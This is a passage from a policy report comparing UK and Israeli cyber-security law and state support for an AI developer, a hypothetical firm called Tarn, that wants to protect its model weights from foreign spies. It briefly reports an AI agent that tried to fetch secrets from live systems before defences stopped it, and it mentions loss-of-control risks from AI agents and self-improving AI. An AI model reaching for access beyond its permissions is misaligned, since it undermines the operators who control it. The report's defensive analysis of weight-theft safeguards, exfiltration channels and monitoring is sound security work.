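The Bill as introduced set the data centre threshold at one megawatt of computing capacity, or ten megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own business. A cluster that can train a leading model would easily exceed both thresholds, so the Bill would cover Tarn's rented data centre but probably not Tarn itself. However, the 2018 regulations already cover cloud computing services, so a developer that sells access to its model over the internet should ask a lawyer whether it is providing one.

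The duty on the data centre would only partly help Tarn. The operator would have to secure the systems its service relies on and report a significant incident within 24 hours. Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* says the technology department and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise data centres jointly, with stronger powers to inspect. But if an intruder logs in to Tarn's servers with a stolen Tarn password, the operator may have done nothing wrong and may not know about the intrusion.

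Designation as a critical supplier depends on whether a failure would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or the day-to-day functioning of society, according to Mondaq. A model that hospitals use every day might meet this test, but a more capable model that only researchers use would not, even though a foreign intelligence service would probably prefer to steal the more capable one.

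The Bill would also let the Secretary of State direct regulators and the organisations they oversee to protect themselves against attack, isolate high-risk systems and improve their monitoring, according to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the aerospace and defence trade body ADS. In August 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra tabled a government amendment that describes these directions as for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests" (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). A minister could not use the power on Tarn while Tarn remained outside the regulations, but could order Tarn's data centre to disconnect a system at short notice, which could interrupt a training run. Tarn's contract with the data centre should set out what happens in that case.

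### The AI amendments

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised changes to the Bill to deal with AI-powered threats and "loss-of-control" risks, in which AI systems act outside human oversight. Infosecurity Magazine reported him as saying the changes would cover reporting serious incidents and near misses, reducing AI-driven risk in essential services and reviewing serious AI incidents. NCSC would also work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on how to contain incidents involving AI agents.

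The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. It is meant to help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and a consultation are due to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Critics disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world. Miller thinks it does too little. He writes that it lets the government gather information only when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, and that when an MP asked for an example in the Commons, the minister said he might have to reply in writing. Miller sells AI security and would gain from stricter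 rules, but an example from his own firm supports his point. One of its agents tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the firm's defences stopped it. Because no incident resulted, reporting the attempt would be voluntary at most.

Both could be right, because a power can be hard to trigger but far-reaching once triggered. Most of the detail will be in the secondary legislation, so a developer should follow the consultation more closely than the clause.

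The amendments are mainly about what a developer's AI does to other people, which doesn't include a spy copying Tarn's weights unless the spy hijacks one of Tarn's own agents to do it. Tarn might therefore have to explain its incidents to the government without getting any more protection against foreign states. No other legislation is on the way to change this. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, in late November the government would not commit to a separate AI bill.

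### The National Cyber Action Plan

The government had not published the plan by 26 November 2026. Martin reports that officials were then aiming for 9 December, after missing earlier targets of the end of 2025, July 2026 and mid-November. The government had disclosed little about the plan, but Martin's sources expected it to have three pillars, called Threat, Growth and Resilience.

Part of what the plan will offer companies is already known. Ministers describe the Cyber Resilience Pledge as a central part of the plan. Companies that sign it promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join Early Warning and require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. In return, the government lists them online as examples of good practice. Tarn would get a little publicity and some better-protected suppliers, but nothing from NCSC that it can't already get.

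A June 2026 speech by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, may be more important. He divided cyberspace into a "near space" of individual organisations, a "far space" where the state attacks its adversaries, and a "mid space" of shared cloud, technology and telecommunications systems, mostly in private hands. He wanted the government to work with providers to strengthen the mid space and disrupt attackers there. An AI developer depends on those shared systems for nearly everything, so it could benefit without signing up to anything. Martin's sources say the plan's implementation timetable will contain the important details.

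### Spying and defending in one organisation

Some companies hesitate to deal with the NCSC at all because it is part of GCHQ. They worry about software flaws and about their own information.

When GCHQ finds a flaw in a widely used product, it can tell the manufacturer, which fixes it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. If it keeps the flaw secret, British companies stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, kept a flaw in Windows for its own use and lost control of the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 other attackers used that tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England.

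In 2018, GCHQ published the Equities Process, its procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including NCSC, considers each flaw. If they do not agree to disclose it, the case goes to a board that includes other departments. The members consider how useful the flaw is for intelligence, how much damage it could do in Britain and whether a fix is possible. NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the process, and the hardest cases can go to the foreign secretary. GCHQ reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

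There is some evidence that this process works in practice. In 2019 NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw that let an attacker take over computers running older versions of Windows remotely, without a password. An intelligence agency could have made good use of it. But one of the process's exceptions covers flaws shared by a partner agency that has already made its own decision about disclosure. That exception could be large, given how closely GCHQ works with the NSA. Outsiders can't tell, because GCHQ does not publish a list of the flaws it has kept secret.

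The case for keeping flaws secret may be getting weaker. Jarvis said in April that Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. If many people can use AI tools to do that, others will probably soon find a flaw that GCHQ keeps secret. NCSC is also getting an AI-powered centre for finding vulnerabilities, so the Equities Process may have many more cases to decide.

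Refusing NCSC's help would not solve this problem for Tarn, though, because GCHQ will keep or disclose the same flaws whether or not Tarn signs up for Early Warning. Tarn would still be exposed to any flaws GCHQ keeps, and it would lose the alerts.

The worry about information does depend on what Tarn hands over. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets an intelligence service use information it obtained for one of its functions in carrying out any other, so what Tarn tells NCSC's defenders could lawfully reach GCHQ's intelligence staff. They might be more interested in Tarn's records of foreign customers than in its firewall settings.

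Regulators are the more ordinary concern, since a company that reports a breach may be giving evidence against itself. In 2023 NCSC signed an agreement with the Information Commissioner, who can fine companies for losing personal data. NCSC agreed not to pass on what a company told it in confidence without first seeking the company's consent, and the Commissioner agreed to treat cooperation with NCSC as a reason to reduce a fine. Information from GCHQ is also exempt from freedom of information requests, so a journalist or a competitor can't obtain Tarn's report that way. These terms are good for companies, but the agreement isn't a law and covers only one regulator.

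The Bill would weaken confidentiality for companies covered by the regulations. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list separate clauses on sharing information under the regulations and on powers to require it, and an operator that must report within 24 hours is not sharing that information in confidence. The government has proposed limiting international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries, according to Telecompaper. Tarn would still deal with NCSC voluntarily, so it could choose what to share. To identify an intruder, NCSC mostly needs technical traces such as hostile addresses, malware samples and login records, which Tarn can provide without sharing customer data or giving access to its weights.

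## What does the UK offer AI developers in particular?

NPSA and NCSC would offer Tarn mostly the same help if it made medical scanners. In 2026 the government also announced several measures specifically about AI, but most of them protect the country from terrorists and hackers who use AI, or from AI agents that escape control. Only a few would protect an AI developer from spies. Ministers tend to announce both kinds as AI security, so a founder could easily think a new measure protects her model when it doesn't.

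The two aims overlap. Someone who steals a model's weights can ignore the developer's restrictions, so a government that worries about dangerous AI has a reason to help developers protect their weights. But the aims require different work, since testing whether a model could help a terrorist does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying it.

### The secure AI infrastructure programme

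The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the AI Security Institute and NCSC run a joint research programme on protecting model weights and other sensitive assets in the computers that train and run advanced models. On 29 January 2026 they opened a call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (UK government, 2026), and invited developers, data centre operators, chip makers, security firms and universities to reply by 28 February.

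The officials asked how organisations protect weights now and how technology could protect them better. For each technology, they asked how soon it would be ready, how much it would slow a system down, and whether an operator could add it to an existing data centre. They also asked who would buy stronger security and how much investment the threat justified, which suggests they were unsure that a market existed.

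The terms limited what a developer could usefully say. Replies had to be unclassified, high-level and no longer than five pages plus annexes, and the government warned that freedom of information law might apply to them. Tarn can more safely describe a specific weakness to NCSC, which is exempt from that law as part of GCHQ.

The call set out eight possible areas of research, and four of them would change how Tarn stores and uses its weights.

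#### Separating the weights from the internet

Governments use cross-domain solutions to move information between secret networks and ordinary ones. These control the crossing point and let through only what fixed rules allow. A simple one might accept plain text in a set format, rebuild each message on the far side so that nothing hidden travels with it, and block everything else. Tarn could keep its weights on an inner network and use a cross-domain solution to pass customers' questions in and the model's answers out.

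The idea is attractive because text takes up so little space. Suppose Tarn's model writes 100,000 tokens a second for all its customers together. At about four bytes a token, that comes to roughly three megabits a second. A thief who took over the whole channel and disguised the weights as answers would need about two months to extract two terabytes, and customers would notice that they were getting no answers. Using 1% of the channel, the thief would need about 16 years. (Compressing the weights first would shorten both times.)

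The checks are hard to make fast and convenient. They must not keep customers waiting, and Tarn's researchers need to bring in software and training data, which are far bulkier than customers' questions. The government wants to find out whether off-the-shelf products can run such checks for AI without slowing it down much.

#### Proving what a machine is running

Tarn rents its data centre, so it needs to know that the machines there are running the software it approved and not a tampered copy. Attestation provides evidence of this. In a typical design, a protected chip takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts. It signs the fingerprints with a key that never leaves the chip and sends them to a server that Tarn controls. If they match Tarn's approved list, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights. The government wants the evidence to cover everything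 from the hardware up to the weights and the components of AI agents.

Attestation shows that software is the approved version, but that version may still have flaws. An insider who can edit the approved list can also defeat the check. Updating firmware (the software built into a component) changes its fingerprint, so in a cluster of thousands of processors, an out-of-date list could lock out legitimate machines in the middle of a training run.

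#### Controlling copies

To try to stop people copying films, streaming services encrypt them and give the key only to approved players. The programme may look at similar digital rights management for weights, so that a stolen file would be useless without a key that only approved processors can get. These controls could also confirm that a system is running exactly the weights Tarn approved, which would help Tarn detect sabotage.

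Weights also share a weak point with films. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, and a processor ordinarily has to decrypt weights to calculate with them, so a thief can try to copy either at that moment. Confidential computing, another of the eight areas, is meant to protect data at that point by isolating it inside the hardware. The government wants it to better resist side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out secrets from, for example, a chip's timing or power use.

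Tarn would have an easier job than a film company, because it has to protect machines in a guarded building rather than millions of televisions. But training changes the weights constantly, and researchers need to inspect them, so controls that suit a finished model may get in the way during training.

#### Watching the links between accelerators

Accelerators are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. They exchange data over very fast internal links, which often bypass the operating system to save time, so ordinary security software may not detect the traffic. An intruder who has broken into one machine could use those links to reach others or to move the model's weights towards a point where they could be sent out of the network.

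The government wants better ways to detect and prevent this. Large transfers are normal in a training cluster, so size alone doesn't make a transfer suspicious. A monitor would need a record of which machines usually exchange data. It could then raise an alarm if, for example, an accelerator began sending weights to a storage server that had never received any.

#### The other areas, and a gap

Advanced cryptography could let a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, though this is still very slow for large models. Better records from across the system would help investigators work out what an intruder accessed. The last area is defence against people who learn about a model by querying it, as in distillation.

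All eight areas concern machines, and none covers a researcher who takes a training method to a new employer or a recruiter who approaches staff online. NPSA, which advises on staff, is not one of the three partners. The technology would still help against some insiders, since an engineer can't upload a file he can't decrypt, but Tarn would have to handle vetting and recruitment separately.

### After the February deadline

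It is hard to tell from outside what the programme has done since February. The government said it would use the replies to refine its research priorities and plan technical pilots, including tests in a controlled environment. It also said it might publish a short summary of the replies without naming anyone.

Some respondents published their replies. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026) argued for moving beyond controls that guard only the edge of a network. The consortium exists to promote confidential computing, so it was recommending its own field, but its point about networks is fair. HackerOne, which organises outside researchers to look for security flaws, published its *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026). The trade body techUK held a discussion for its members, advertised in its *Member roundtable*. Developers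 had less reason to publish their replies, because a good reply would describe their weaknesses.

In June, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) reported a year's progress on the country's technology strategy, but it did not list the programme among the achievements in AI or cyber security. The omission proves little, since officials may not want to advertise work on stopping foreign spies, and four months is a short time for research. But Tarn can't plan its next cluster around pilots it knows nothing about. It would do better to ask NCSC before construction starts, because some of these defences may be difficult to add later.

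Some related research has public funding. The AI Security Institute says it had already backed C3Infer, a project at Imperial College London on running models confidentially. In June, DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) announced £18 million for research on hardware security, including the security of computer memory. The government favours CHERI, a British design in which the processor itself stops a program from reaching memory it has no permission to use. The kind of flaw that CHERI prevents causes about 70% of software vulnerabilities, according to the June progress report. But the companies that have agreed to use it plan to put it in devices such as smart meters, drones and routers, so it may be a long time before it protects a training cluster.

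The hardware plan is probably also the "AI sovereignty plan" in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, since both total £1.1 billion and include £750 million for a supercomputer. Sovereignty here means reducing Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers of chips and models. That is a different problem from espionage, since a country could make all its own chips and still have its best model stolen.

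### The code of practice for AI cyber security

Tarn can use DSIT's code of practice for AI cyber security now. DSIT proposed it as a voluntary code that would become the basis for a global standard, and received 123 responses when it consulted on the proposal between May and August 2024. DSIT published the code in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification later that year.

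The code has 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should track their models and data, control access to them, and separate the environments where they build and adjust models from the rest of their systems. A developer that sells access to a model should limit how fast customers can query it, which slows attempts to copy the model through queries. The code also covers suppliers, security testing before release, monitoring, and the secure disposal of old models and data.

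This is a sensible baseline, and more specific to AI than Cyber Essentials or NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, but it doesn't specify which attackers a system should withstand. Tarn could follow it carefully and still be at around SL2 on RAND's scale, well short of what it would need against a determined state.

Tarn can also ignore the code, although a customer or investor could require it in a contract. The government has announced a £90 million fund to encourage companies to adopt Cyber Essentials and official codes of practice, with targeted help for groups such as the NHS and small and medium-sized businesses. Tarn has 300 staff, just above the usual limit of 250 for a medium-sized business.

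### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

Ken McCallum, MI5's director-general, announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre in a speech on 13 October 2026. MI5 had launched it earlier in the year at its London headquarters, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. Its analysts combine secret and public information to judge which AI threats are real. They draw on the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC, according to UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK*, citing Politico. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and state threats. The new centre should spare ministers conflicting assessments from different agencies, but ministers still decide what to do.

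McCallum's examples were terrorists using AI to plan attacks, drones, personalised propaganda and biological weapons, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). They did not include the theft of a model. The centre does cover threats from states, so its analysts may well study which foreign services want British AI. If they learned that one was interested in Tarn, NPSA or NCSC could warn the company. Nobody has promised this, though, and Tarn would compete for attention with many other cases, since McCallum said MI5's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in ten years.

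### The measures of 12 October 2026

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes a package of measures that the government announced the day before McCallum's speech. The government would extend the work of two pilots that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its systems. The package also included the proposed AI changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the joint work on incidents involving AI agents.

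The main opportunity for a developer is commercial, because a government that uses frontier AI to defend its systems needs a supplier. None of these measures would help Tarn keep spies out.

The government also promised support for AI verification, which means checking a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. This funding might indirectly improve security, because developers need much the same technology to confirm for themselves which model is running on which machines (attestation) as to prove it to an inspector. Details of the support were due in the following months.

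Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said the government had committed to "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that the government was only considering incident reporting, which might apply just to the victims, such as hospitals and utilities.

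She was right about the announcement, but the part about new powers soon went out of date, because the government tabled its amendment to the Bill a week later. She was concerned about the harm AI could do to the public, but the same gap exists for espionage. Nothing in the October package requires developers to protect their model weights, even though the public would also suffer if a hostile state stole a dangerous model.

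### The November letter and the offer of testing

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI, and his office published the letter the next day. The passages of the letter reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* are about human control of AI. The institute warned that companies were getting closer to AI that improves itself without human involvement, and that current safety techniques might not work on much more capable systems.

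Burnham responded with four principles for an international agreement, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. One includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which could cover the theft of model weights but could equally mean stopping criminals from using a model that is on sale. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards, which may show whether governments see security against spies as part of AI safety.

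Burnham also offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models. These evaluations test how a model behaves and don't check whether the company's network is secure. They may add a small risk, depending on the arrangements. If testers send questions to a model on Tarn's own servers, they never hold the weights, but a copy on a government computer would be one more to protect. Tarn should settle where the model will run before agreeing to a test.

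The US government may also have a say if a developer has an American parent. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, there were reports in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. By 12 October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements.

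The same article describes Britain as home to no major AI developer. That is debatable, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a new British company, Ineffable, raised $1.1 billion in 2026. But a company with researchers in London may keep its weights elsewhere. If the weights are in an American data centre, British research on secure infrastructure can protect them only if the American operator adopts it, and the most useful British help may be NPSA's advice to the company's London staff.

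## How does Israel defend private companies, and what would its cyber defence bill change?

The National Cyber Directorate is the main civilian agency that Israeli companies deal with on computer security. It does roughly the same work as Britain's NCSC, but it is part of the prime minister's office, not an intelligence service. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, used to do part of this work, and the government moved most of it out over several years. The Directorate operates mainly under government decisions that give it little power over private companies. A bill that would create powers over private companies passed the first of its three votes in June 2026.

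### From the Shin Bet to the Directorate

The oldest part of the system still in use is a 1998 law on security in public bodies. It lists organisations, some of them companies, that must follow a state agency's security instructions, an arrangement this report calls designation followed by direction. For the country's most critical computer systems, the agency was the Shin Bet, working through its National Information Security Authority. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes that unit's operations as heavy-handed.

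In August 2011 the government adopted Resolution 3611, which set up a National Cyber Bureau in the prime minister's office to advise ministers and coordinate policy. In February 2015, Resolution 2444 added the National Cyber Defense Authority to prevent attacks and respond to them in real time. A companion decision, Resolution 2443, made ministries responsible for promoting cyber defence in the sectors they already regulated. Chachko explains in *Persistent Aggrandizement* that such resolutions are executive directives that ministers issue without a vote in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

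Moving the Shin Bet's responsibilities did take legislation, so in August 2016 the Knesset passed a temporary amendment to the 1998 law that let the new authority take over the defence of critical computer systems. The authority had a national computer emergency response team (CERT) running by 2017. The authority and the bureau had overlapping jobs, so the government merged them into the National Cyber Directorate in 2018.

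### Who protects whom

| Body | Whom it protects | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Directorate, including the CERT | Any civilian organisation, and critical infrastructure in particular | Listed infrastructure must follow its instructions, while others may ignore its advice |
| Sector units in ministries | Organisations that the ministry regulates, such as hospitals or power companies | Whatever the ministry's existing laws allow |
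| Shin Bet | The country against spies, and the networks of the main telecoms operators | Listed operators must follow its instructions |
| Malmab, the defence ministry's security department | The ministry, and arms makers that the defence minister names by order | Named arms makers must follow its instructions |

The Shin Bet and the Directorate divide responsibility for cyber defence. According to NIDS, the Shin Bet's role covers essential telecommunications, including the operators Bezeq, Pelephone and Hot and a company that runs submarine cables. Shwartz Altshuler writes in *Israel is under cyberattack. Why are we still debating a defense law?* that the Shin Bet oversees critical infrastructure, but that fits the position before 2016 better than the present one.

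A company targeted by spies might need both agencies. It would call the Directorate if hackers broke into its servers. If a foreign service recruited one of its engineers, the Shin Bet would handle the case, because its statutory functions include countering espionage. A company could face both risks at once, since Iran and its allies have used social media to recruit Israelis and have also attacked computers.

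### What an ordinary company receives

If Tarn moved to Tel Aviv, it could report an attack to the CERT's incident centre at any hour, receive warnings about current threats and follow the Directorate's published guidance. If it had an intruder, the Directorate's staff could help it respond, working on its systems with Tarn's consent. Tarn would get much the same support in Britain. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Israel's Version of Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, a critique by Hebrew University researchers of a 2021 draft law, describes the Directorate as a hub of technical information and expertise that leaves companies responsible for their own security.

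Very little regulation would bind Tarn. Banks, hospitals and telecoms companies have sector regulators, but Shwartz Altshuler points out that many businesses are under no cyber defence regulation. Privacy law covers the personal data Tarn holds, but not its model weights. The one temporary exception has been the emergency regulations ministers used during the war that began in October 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The newspaper reported in January 2026 that the Directorate still worked largely through executive decisions and such regulations. A company in Israel today should check which emergency regulations remain in force.

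### What the State Comptroller found

The State Comptroller, who audits the Israeli government, published a report in June 2026 on how the state had prepared for cyber attacks and coped with them during the war. It treats attacks as a way to collect intelligence as well as cause damage. According to Ynetnews' *Government indifference, exposed databases*, attackers used psychological warfare and tried to overload websites early in the war, then moved on to wiping data and gathering intelligence on citizens and sensitive processes.

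The finding that matters most to companies is that most of the guidelines the Directorate writes for the sector units in ministries had remained "recommendations only", without significant powers of enforcement. A hospital's protection therefore depended on how much its ministry cared about cyber defence. When the government drafted the Bill, it similarly noted that ministries differed widely in the money, skills and tools they put into cyber defence, and that the sectors' defences differed as a result.

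Ministers had also paid little attention to cyber threats. Between roughly 2013 and mid-2025, prime ministers held one dedicated discussion of them in the Security Cabinet, in 2018. Israel held no national cyber drill in the six years before the war. The first tabletop exercise took place in November 2024, about a year into the fighting, and no politician took part.

The President's Residence shows what can happen when no agency has authority over an organisation's cyber security. No cyber authority guided it until September 2024, although it held medical, social and financial data on nearly 100,000 people who had applied for pardons. Its staff sent pardon requests to other offices over the open internet without encryption. The Residence replied that nobody's information had leaked and that it had asked for voluntary guidance before the audit began. Even if both claims are true, a voluntary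 system protects only organisations that ask for guidance.

The Directorate replied that its work in the war had stopped Israel's enemies from damaging the functioning of the country or human life. That is a reasonable defence against a charge of failing to stop sabotage, but it is little evidence that the Directorate prevented espionage, which rarely disrupts anything.

### Has the Bill become law?

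The National Cyber Defense Bill had not become law by the end of November 2026. The Knesset approved it at first reading on 8 June, the day before the Comptroller's report came out, with no votes against. The i24NEWS headline *Israel adopts a cybersecurity law in its first reading* suggests that the Bill had become law, but the article explains that two readings remained. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Bill would go next to the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, which prepares it for those votes.

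Yossi Karadi, who heads the Directorate, had hoped the Bill would pass by March, but with elections due in October, The Jerusalem Post expected the Knesset to finish it no earlier than 2027. The outgoing Knesset passed a last batch of laws in July. The four major ones in The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset legislative blitz* concerned the army, the judiciary, state benefits and press freedom, and did not include the cyber Bill. In November a temporary Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee in the new Knesset elected Avigdor Liberman as its chair, according to the Israeli news site Davar. He spoke about conscription, the defence budget and the home front, but did not mention the cyber Bill.

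A new Knesset can continue work on the bill instead of starting again if the new government asks, because Israeli law allows this for government bills that passed their first reading under the previous Knesset. But the committee could still change any of the provisions below.

### What the Bill would require

The Government of Israel published its bill, *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), on 27 May 2026. In the explanatory notes, it justifies compulsion by pointing to a market failure: many organisations underinvest in security because they don't fully account for the risk of an attack, and the damage can spread far beyond them. For example, Shwartz Altshuler describes how a November 2023 attack on one hosting company, Signature-IT, disrupted retailers' websites and the systems of companies including Osem, Israir and Toyota Israel.

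The Bill would first require every organisation, including any business, to take reasonable security measures suited to its activities and level of risk. According to Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, what is reasonable also depends on the cost of protection relative to the organisation's resources. The government presents this duty as a clarification of existing law, and the Bill sets no specific penalty for breaching it. A customer whose data leaked might still cite the duty in a lawsuit.

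The bill would place heavier duties on "essential organisations", meaning government bodies and larger organisations in listed sectors. In January, The Jerusalem Post estimated that 400 to 600 organisations would have to report attacks. They would also have to meet a basic level of defence that includes assessing risks, mapping their systems, planning for incidents and controlling risks from suppliers. Under the January draft, a company could meet the requirements by following the relevant parts of ISO 27001 and 27002, two widely used international standards, apparently without full certification. Under the May version, a company that already applies NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls, could avoid some duties by filing an affidavit.

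This is a sensible floor. On RAND's scale it would probably put a developer near SL2.

An essential organisation would also have to report any "significant" attack to both the Directorate and its own regulator. An attack is significant if it disrupts the organisation's services or involves unauthorised access to a major information asset, which the Bill defines as information whose compromise could seriously harm national security or public safety. The explanatory notes explicitly mention leaks of such information. This definition of a significant attack suits espionage better than the British scale for sorting incidents, which depends heavily on disruption. A developer could reasonably argue that the weights of a model able to help build weapons are a major information asset. The weights of an ordinary customer-service model probably would not be, however much they cost to train.

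### What officials could do to a company

The first of the Bill's two kinds of order is preventive. The head of the Directorate could order an essential organisation in writing to deal urgently with any risk that could enable a severe attack on the organisation or through it. For example, he might order a company to disconnect a remote-access product that hackers have just learned to exploit. He could not delegate this power to his staff.

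The second applies during a severe attack. A summary of the January draft by the Israeli law firm Amit, Pollak, Matalon, published by Chambers, describes the procedure. Once a senior official decides that the attack is severe, the company gets a reasonable time to find, stop or contain it. If the company doesn't act properly, officials can issue instructions, including orders to hand over information, subject to limits of proportionality and privacy. Government bodies don't get this time to act first.

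In some cases officials could go beyond giving instructions and act on the company's computer data themselves. The Bill defines such actions as scanning or removing material related to the attack, installing software that works only inside the organisation's network, blocking or disconnecting a computer, and copying computer material. Copying should worry an AI developer most. An official investigating a theft of weights might want an image of the server that holds them, which would create another copy to guard. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping login records and network logs on separate machines, so that investigators can get their evidence without accessing the weights.

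Most breaches would carry a fine of NIS 640,000, which regulators could double for repeat offences. For a company with a turnover of NIS 40 million a year, one fine would be 1.6% of turnover. A single fine would have little effect on a frontier developer with hundreds of millions in funding.

Personal liability for officers may have more effect. Officers would have to supervise compliance and do everything possible to prevent certain violations, and could be fined themselves. If the company or an employee committed an offence under the law, a court would presume that the officer had failed in this duty unless the officer proved otherwise. Gornitzky therefore advises directors and senior managers to take an active part in managing cyber risk and to document it. Gornitzky sells compliance advice, but this recommendation follows fairly directly from the presumption.

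### Why the earlier drafts failed

The government published comparable drafts in 2018 and 2021. Both gave the Directorate itself strong powers over private networks.

The 2018 draft would have let the Directorate demand information from any organisation, enter premises, seize equipment and work on a company's compromised systems. Work on those systems would have required the company's consent or a warrant, except for 24 hours in an emergency. Officials could have used these powers to protect a "vital interest", which covered the economy, public health, privacy and anything else the prime minister declared vital. A detection system would also have collected security information in real time from covered organisations and, under some conditions, from telecoms companies. Housen-Couriel noted in *A Look at Israel's New Draft Cybersecurity Law* that this database was already controversial because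 it would inevitably collect large amounts of private and corporate data.

The privacy objections were only part of the reason that the 2018 draft failed. In 2017 the heads of the Shin Bet, the Mossad foreign intelligence service and the other main security agencies wrote to the prime minister that an earlier version ignored their existing powers and could severely harm their work. Israel then went through a year and a half of political deadlock, followed by the pandemic.

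The 2021 version was shorter and would have expired after two years. If a company refused to cooperate, the Directorate could have asked a court, without the company present, for access to its servers. The company would have paid the cost, and the Directorate would have accepted no liability. The Federmann researchers doubted this power was needed, since they had seen no strong sign of companies refusing to cooperate in a crisis. They also worried that companies would grow careless if they expected the state to take over. Gaby Portnoy, who ran the Directorate from 2022 to 2025, later blamed part of the delay on the decision to write a law for the whole country and on security bodies' differing views of how things should be.

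### Does the 2026 text answer the objections?

The Bill answers the institutional ones fairly well. It exempts the Shin Bet, the Mossad, the army, the police and the defence ministry, and leaves organisations already covered by the 1998 law under that law. It also keeps the existing regulators. The government considered giving all powers to the Directorate but decided against it because ministries know their sectors better. Each ministry's unit would inspect and fine companies, with professional guidance from the Directorate. In a formal opinion of 2 March 2026, the Israel Democracy Institute described the draft's approach as managed decentralisation and credited the government with serious preparatory work, but raised several difficulties. One obvious difficulty is that the ministries whose uneven efforts the government complains about would do the enforcing. The Bill requires ministries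 to report data on essential organisations to the Directorate at least every quarter, which would at least show which ministries are weak.

The bill is more careful about privacy than its predecessors. Officials could use personal data only for cyber defence, would have to keep it confidential and would normally have to delete it within two years. The Directorate's listed functions do not include the constant real-time collection in the 2018 draft, although national and sector operations centres would still share information. In the January version, the Directorate would report to the attorney-general and the Knesset's defence committee at least once a year, which is less often than it did under the emergency regulations.

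The objection to intervention still applies, but less strongly, because officials could now step in only after a severe attack and an inadequate response from the company. That is a much higher bar than a broadly defined vital interest. But Shwartz Altshuler goes too far in writing that the proposal does not seek access to companies' computers, since the Bill spells out what officials may do on them. For an AI developer, the most important details of the final text will be whether officials need a warrant before they access a private system and whether trade secrets are protected as explicitly as personal data. The Federmann researchers raised the issue of intellectual property in 2021, and the rule on deleting personal data would not protect model weights.

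Parts of the industry have called the 2026 proposal draconian, or a solution to a problem that doesn't exist. The second complaint is hard to defend on basic standards, given the Comptroller's findings. But the findings don't show that companies refuse help during attacks, so the case for the intervention power is weaker than the case for the rest of the Bill.

### Would an AI developer be covered?

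The Bill has no category for AI developers. Its sectors are the government itself, communications, energy, water, health, chemicals, transport, local government, food and essential supplies, agriculture, and digital and hosting services. Whether Tarn fell under digital and hosting services would depend on how it sold its model.

If Tarn sold access over the internet, it would probably be at least a *digital service provider*. The Bill's definition covers software services supplied to others where the provider's computers connect to the customer's or regularly send them material. It excludes software sold as an online service by a company whose annual turnover in Israel is NIS 5 million or less, which might exempt a small developer or perhaps one that sells almost entirely abroad.

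The requirements for becoming an *essential organisation* are stricter. Under the January draft, a digital company had to supply a service on a list and meet one of three conditions: annual turnover of at least NIS 40 million, at least 50 employees, or a customer in the government or the defence establishment. Tarn, with three hundred staff, would meet the employee condition. The list included cloud computing, data centres, identity management, search engines and social networks, but not AI models. The nearest entry was "core business services" delivered online, which might cover a model that companies use to run their operations. A broad reading of that entry would include a great many Israeli software firms, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 400 to 600 organisations in all sectors, so regulators probably had a narrower reading in mind. The government changed some thresholds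 before May (the one for water companies rose from 250,000 users to 500,000 consumers), so a developer should check the Third Schedule of the current text before relying on any of these numbers.

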